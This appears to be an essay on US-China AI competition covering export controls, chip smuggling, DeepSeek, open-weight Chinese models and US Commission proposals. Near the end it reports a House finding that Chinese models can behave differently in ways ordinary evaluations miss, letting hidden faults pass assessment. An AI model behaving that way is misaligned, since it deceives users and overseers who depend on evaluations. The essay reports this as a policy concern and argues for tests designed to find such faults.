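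The other idea is to move from selling advanced chips to renting them. Under the Commission's plan, chips above a certain performance level that are not banned from export outright would be available only through the cloud. A Chinese customer could use the chips remotely, but the chips would stay in a data centre run by someone else. The cloud company would have to check its customers' identities and report suspected military use or spying. Miller argues that the United States loses track of a chip once a company sells it, but can keep some control over a chip that the company rents out.

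Renting would also let the cloud company cut off a customer who broke the rules. However, the company would have to detect the same kinds of front companies that fool exporters today. The plan would also give Chinese developers computing power that a complete ban would deny them, so it makes more sense as a way to keep chips from the Chinese military than as a way to hold back Chinese AI as a whole.

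### Can reorganisation settle disagreements?

Schneider reminded the two commissioners that Biden's cabinet members had controlled different economic tools and disagreed about how aggressively to use them. He asked how a new body would solve that, and whether it would simply move the decisions to the White House.

Kuiken replied that consolidation would put the issues under one senior leader, who could sit in Commerce, the Treasury or a standalone agency. The Commission had stayed "silent" on where, and he noted that jurisdiction over export controls and sanctions is controversial among congressional committees.

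Miller instead pointed to incentives. The undersecretary who runs export controls works for a commerce secretary whose main job is to promote American business, so the secretary has a reason to resist tough controls. Miller thinks a separate body would remove that conflict. Schneider objected that other parts of the government would still want more exports, stable financial markets or cheap oil. Miller accepted that the reform could succeed only as part of a wider national economic security strategy, which he said successive administrations had lacked.

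The two answers don't fit together well. Kuiken treats putting the new body in Commerce as an acceptable option, but if Miller is right about the commerce secretary, that would leave export controls with the same conflict and expose sanctions to it too.

Kuiken's answer would also do more to reduce delay than to resolve disagreement. A single agency might bring a question to the president sooner, but the president could then decide to loosen the controls. This was a real possibility in 2025, when the Commission wrote in its annual report that bans on advanced chip exports had become leverage in trade negotiations with China. Schneider asked why BIS should be given more intelligence if the administration had effectively paused new export controls for a year. Miller said supporters of controls had to make a better case for them. He is right, and no reorganisation would do that political work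 for them.

### Would better enforcement slow China down?

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, doubt that chip embargoes have the intended effect. In a Newsweek article summarised by CSET, their research centre, they argue that embargoes on China "push its scientists toward creative solutions", and cite DeepSeek's models. Their proposals include making people in China's technology transfer networks register as foreign agents, and fast-tracking citizenship for skilled researchers who respect rules on proprietary technology. They see these as temporary measures that can't replace investment in American science.

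Kuiken and Schriver also cite DeepSeek, but as a sign that China is getting around the controls. DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether the company used its chips cleverly or had more of them than the controls were meant to allow, and both may be true.

The scale of smuggling is better evidence that enforcement matters. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, reported in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that a Justice Department indictment involved more than $2.5 billion in diverted Nvidia servers. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a House committee accused China of using smuggling networks and "industrial-scale fraud" to obtain advanced chip technology. The next day, the Commission concluded that China's military was seeking Nvidia's best chips but that export controls were keeping it behind,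 according to Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

FDD Action, the House committee and the Commission all favour strict controls, and an indictment does not prove guilt. Still, buyers would have little reason to take such risks if Chinese chips or clever programming were good enough substitutes. Hannas and Chang may be right that scarcity encourages invention, but it could still leave Chinese developers with less compute than they want.

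It is harder to say how much leakage better enforcement could stop. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno found that CoCom, which Kuiken and Schriver offer as a model, didn't keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. They consider today's controls similarly porous. They also warn that control lists tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. This is a problem for Kuiken and Schriver, who want new controls as well as better enforcement of the old ones.

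But leaky export controls can still slow a rival and raise its expenses. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Kuiken and Schriver similarly say that controls can't maintain the American lead on their own, and that the government should also invest in making chips at home, as it began to do under the CHIPS and Science Act.

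### American dependence on China

Export controls work because China depends on American technology, but the United States also depends on China. Kuiken expects "a cycle of measures and countermeasures". In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets, cars and weapons. In its report that year, the Commission asked whether the United States could still win a contest of economic restrictions, and saw growing evidence that the American advantage was eroding.

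In RealClearWorld's *US Biotech Future Is Now Made in China* (2025), Kuiken argues that this kind of dependence grew in biotech over three decades, through decisions that each made sense for the company involved. Drug companies first moved basic manufacturing abroad to cut costs by 30 to 40 per cent, then outsourced research, and finally began licensing whole groups of new drugs from Chinese firms. Meanwhile, Beijing subsidised its own producers. He writes that China now controls 40 per cent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients, the parts of medicines that treat the illness, and could use them as a "kill switch" for American healthcare.

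His remedies include an industry partnership modelled on Sematech, a consortium that helped American chipmakers recover in the 1980s. He would also pay hospitals and suppliers more for choosing medicines made in the United States or allied countries, and require labels that show where a drug came from.

He opens the article with the shortage of the cancer drugs cisplatin and carboplatin, which is a poor example. The shortage began when a factory in India stopped production after American inspectors found serious quality problems, and US regulators eased it partly by allowing imports of cisplatin from China. The wider risk is real but hard to measure. Miller told ChinaTalk that after months of research the Commission could give only ranges for American reliance on Chinese ingredients, because the law hadn't required the Food and Drug Administration to collect the data.

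The export control article is about China's ability to get American technology quickly through smugglers and front companies, rather than about slowly built dependence. Both articles reflect the belief that companies pursuing their own interests won't protect national security unless the government changes their incentives. On ChinaTalk, Kuiken extended the argument about dependence to rare earths, and said China typically builds such positions gradually, "before anyone notices the shift".

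### What had changed by late 2026

Congress had not created the economic statecraft agency by late 2026. FDD Action reported in April that the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to take up several narrower bills, including the MATCH Act, which targets chipmaking machines already in China. The group's briefers thought the act, if enforced, could make Huawei's chipmaking machines obsolete within a few years.

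In January the administration began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Commission had requested the opposite, a "policy of denial", two months earlier. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called the new policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. The rule is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rental plan, which would have let Chinese customers use such chips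 remotely under a licence exception, with identity checks.

Two days later, the Commission published a more modest proposal. It asked Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to make companies selling advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales won't take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs, Radio Free Asia reported. The certification would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, all of which can limit AI chip production. Certification is only needed if some sales are legal, so the Commission was accepting a trade it had tried to restrict much more tightly a year before.

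Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted Congress to take the lead. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), they accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race. On 2 December, analysts at Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, described a choice between bargaining over the controls with Beijing and enforcing them strictly. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, they judged that the government was more likely to end up somewhere between the two.

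## Chinese AI after DeepSeek

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Commission proposed the AGI program, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released the finished version, R1, on 20 January 2025. It nearly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading American reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could download and run it. It also released six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers.

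A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had assumed that leading models needed huge numbers of the best chips, but DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure left out research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. R1 also surprised officials in Washington, who had expected export controls to keep Chinese companies further behind.

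Kuiken and Schriver cited DeepSeek as a sign that China was evading US export controls, and Kuiken also cited it as a reason to expect hidden progress. It is weak evidence for either claim. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls and could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek may also have used smuggled chips, but the model alone doesn't prove it. The company also hid very little, since it had previewed R1 in November and published V3 with a technical report in December. People in Washington were surprised mainly because few of them had been paying attention.

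### The two loops

In *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper from March 2026, the policy analyst Ngor Luong instead argues that China gains by giving models away and using them widely.

The first loop starts with price. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The two scored the same on an index that combines many tests. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so developers can adapt a model to their needs and upload the result for others to adapt again. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. The most downloaded model there late that year was a small one for captioning videos. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had adapted it from one of Alibaba's models, which let it avoid the most expensive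 stage of training.

The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer takes a free model, adapts it to a job such as spotting defects, and runs it on cheap hardware beside the production line. Cameras and sensors there collect data that isn't available on the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then do more work and generate more data. Luong expects such data to become more valuable as developers run out of good public text, which the research group Epoch AI thinks could happen between 2026 and 2032.

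The first loop produces a large supply of small models, which the second uses. Nvidia researchers argued in a position paper that such models can handle most of the routine subtasks in AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so export controls barely affect them. Luong concludes that American policy "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition".

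### A contest without a finish line

In the 2024 proposal, the Commission treated AGI as something one country would acquire first. In Luong's account, no single model decides the competition. A country can lead in robotics while trailing in chatbots, and its advantage grows gradually as more companies adopt AI. The AGI program's contracts and priority orders would have gone to frontier developers and their data centres, which would have done little to get AI into American factories. Luong suggests that Congress consider extending the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's science program, to manufacturing and logistics.

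Chinese plans contain the phrase 通用人工智能, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". According to the USCC paper, Chinese documents use it to mean broadly capable AI that doesn't have to match human intelligence, and the aim is to develop the economy, for example by making factories more productive. Some of the American belief in a Chinese AGI program may come from this translation.

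Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications, but are not trying to achieve AGI. His testimony contradicts the claim by Jacob Helberg, one of Kuiken's partners on the 2024 proposal, that China was racing towards AGI.

But China's companies don't necessarily share its policymakers' views. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from systems that learn by acting in the physical world, and the draft of China's latest five-year plan calls for exploring ways to develop general AI. The second loop could therefore be both an alternative to AGI and a slower route to it.

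Luong also leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacked chips. If the shortage was the reason, Beijing might join an American-style race once it had enough chips, and the absence of such a race today would be weak evidence about what China wants.

### How strong the evidence is

Luong has much better evidence for the first loop, because Hugging Face counts downloads and derivatives. Her main factory example is a plant in Guangdong where AI quality inspection reduced equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan, about $140,000, a year. The saving is small, and the example shows only that data improved inspection at one plant. For the second loop to give China a national advantage, data from many plants would have to improve models that other companies use, and the USCC paper contains no measured case of this.

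Manufacturers also have good reasons to keep production data from competitors. Tang Jie, a cofounder of the AI company Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and was holding back its models. To address this, Beijing created a National Data Administration in 2023 and lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, but neither measure requires factories to share useful data.

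Ordinary users still prefer American products. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, compared with 451 million for DeepSeek. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in China used AI in the second half of that year, compared with 28.3 per cent in the United States, though it had less data on China. Website visits don't include companies that download a model and run it themselves, so these figures matter less for Luong's argument than they seem to.

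### The compute gap

The American lead is clearest in compute. The USCC figures for 2025 imply that xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The paper also cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI that year, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Bank of America put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure.

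On 6 December, Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it. Chi and Xu (2026) reported the remark in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Yan had a reason to blame the hardware, since he was promising a stronger version soon. He also said his team had responded by redesigning the system, making it 55 times more efficient in two months. His account supports both sides of the argument about export controls, which seem to hold Chinese developers back but also push them to use computing power more efficiently.

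The gap in model capabilities is smaller. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, and notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If other capabilities spread as quickly, the first country to build AGI might not stay ahead for long, which weakens the case for racing. A lead of a few months also gives Americans little reason to relax, as Kuiken has argued since 2024.

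Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a broader case against complacency. It warns of "AI stack myopia", a fixation on the current sources of the US lead that ignores how China will use its own strengths as the technology changes. Luong makes a similar argument about frontier models and chips. But Rhodium also criticises technology executives who write manifestos about the "godlike capabilities" they are building, and this scepticism is hard to reconcile with the 2024 recommendation. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

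### The visit of July 2026

The Commission had not sent a delegation to China for five years when it proposed the AGI program. In July 2026, Kuiken and Schriver led one to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, the home city of DeepSeek and Alibaba. It was the first since 2019 and came two months after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, as Wu noted in *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (2026). Before leaving, Kuiken said that China was changing faster than Washington's understanding of it, and that much of the American debate relied on assumptions several years out of date. He wanted to replace some of them with first-hand facts.

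The delegation had asked to meet leaders in AI, robotics and biotechnology, but Chinese technology companies refused. Kuiken said that it had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies, and that this was itself a data point. *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (观察者网, 2026) reports his remarks in Chinese, along with those of two analysts who thought the refusals made sense. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said that China sees the Commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. David Zhang of Trivium China, a research firm, said that anything a company told the commissioners could appear in their annual report as a reason for new restrictions.

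The timing was also bad. The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Kuiken advises Anthropic, which would have given Moonshot another reason to stay away.

Zhang's explanation for the refusals is simpler than the idea that Chinese companies are hiding their best work, and it would apply equally to a company with nothing to hide. The commissioners had what they called frank discussions with the people who agreed to see them, and Kuiken committed them to "seeking to return at least annually", as Han Li reported in the South China Morning Post. They won't learn much about Chinese AI from more visits unless the companies agree to talk.

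### Data and the 2026 annual report

Kuiken's recent public comments on Chinese AI have been mostly about data. In an August interview about a new Commission report, he told Reuters that over the past five years China had consolidated its data, found ways to label and refine it, and made new data quickly available to those who could use it (Chen, *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, 2026). He thought this both helped Chinese innovation and strengthened the Communist Party's control. He was promoting a national data strategy that would treat data as an economic asset.

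This is close to Luong's second loop. The Commission's August report said Chinese factories and industrial robots supply data that could help China develop robot software for commercial and military use. It also said major American developers had already used most of the training text on the open internet. Kuiken has not withdrawn his support for the AGI program, but his top priority in this interview would help the United States compete in the kind of contest Luong describes.

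The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission developed both subjects in the annual report it published on 18 November. Chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", covers how China turns data "into assets and ammunition". Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers what the Commission calls China's bid to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights". The Commission had published a plain-English glossary of the stack in June.

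"Control" is a strong word for China's present position. Chinese companies are strong in open-weight models, at the top of the stack, but still trail in advanced chips, at the bottom. China may well be trying to build every layer itself, as Chan says, but that doesn't mean it can control the layers other countries use.

The report's main data proposal is an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data and recognises it as an asset, according to Radio Free Asia. Data brokers would need people's consent to sell or share their personal information. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. These rules would protect Americans' privacy, but the second loop depends on data from machines, and restricting the sale of personal information won't give American robot makers the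 factory data the Commission thinks they lack.

The Commission also found that mainland-controlled companies accounted for 96 per cent of stock market listings in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and described the city as an important channel for Chinese technology companies to raise international capital. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed there in January. That is tiny compared with American spending on AI, but a listing helps a laboratory that gives away its models fund the development of new ones.

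### Chinese models in American companies

The Commission's recommendation on open-weight models concerns their use inside the United States. The Commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited authorisations for Chinese models in designated uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. It also wants companies to disclose more about where their models come from.

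Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the same problem. Their investigation focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already widely used across the economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want.

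The House committees and the Commission's staff both see openness as a deliberate Chinese strategy and want a stronger American alternative. They differ more over where Chinese progress comes from. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of it to capabilities that Chinese companies extracted from American models, for instance by training their own models on those models' answers. Luong gives Chinese laboratories more credit for refining and popularising techniques that are now standard.

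Both accounts may be partly right, but they call for different policies. American developers can slow Chinese companies by guarding their models better if those companies rely heavily on extraction, but this will have much less effect if Chinese engineers are making the important advances themselves. DeepSeek's R1 fits Luong's account fairly well, because other developers could study and use its published method.

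The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove. The comparison overstates how hard it is to switch. A carrier has to send workers to replace equipment on its towers, but a company can often change its AI model by editing software and testing the result. Finding the Chinese models is harder, because after several rounds of adaptation a company may not know that its supplier started with Qwen. The Commission's proposal for disclosure therefore makes sense.

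Security assessments may be less reliable, since the House committees found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, an independent assessor could approve a model with a hidden fault, and the approval might lead users to trust it more. The Commission's plan would need both independent assessors and tests designed to find such faults.

China could also restrict the supply. On 16 October, Beijing published draft rules that would limit or ban exports of 23 advanced AI technologies, including large language models, according to 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of an analysis by the think tank Bruegel. If the final rules covered published model weights, they would cut off much of the foreign use that drives Luong's first loop. They might also push foreign users towards paid services run from China, which would fit the House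 committees' finding that China has begun to profit from the dependence it created.
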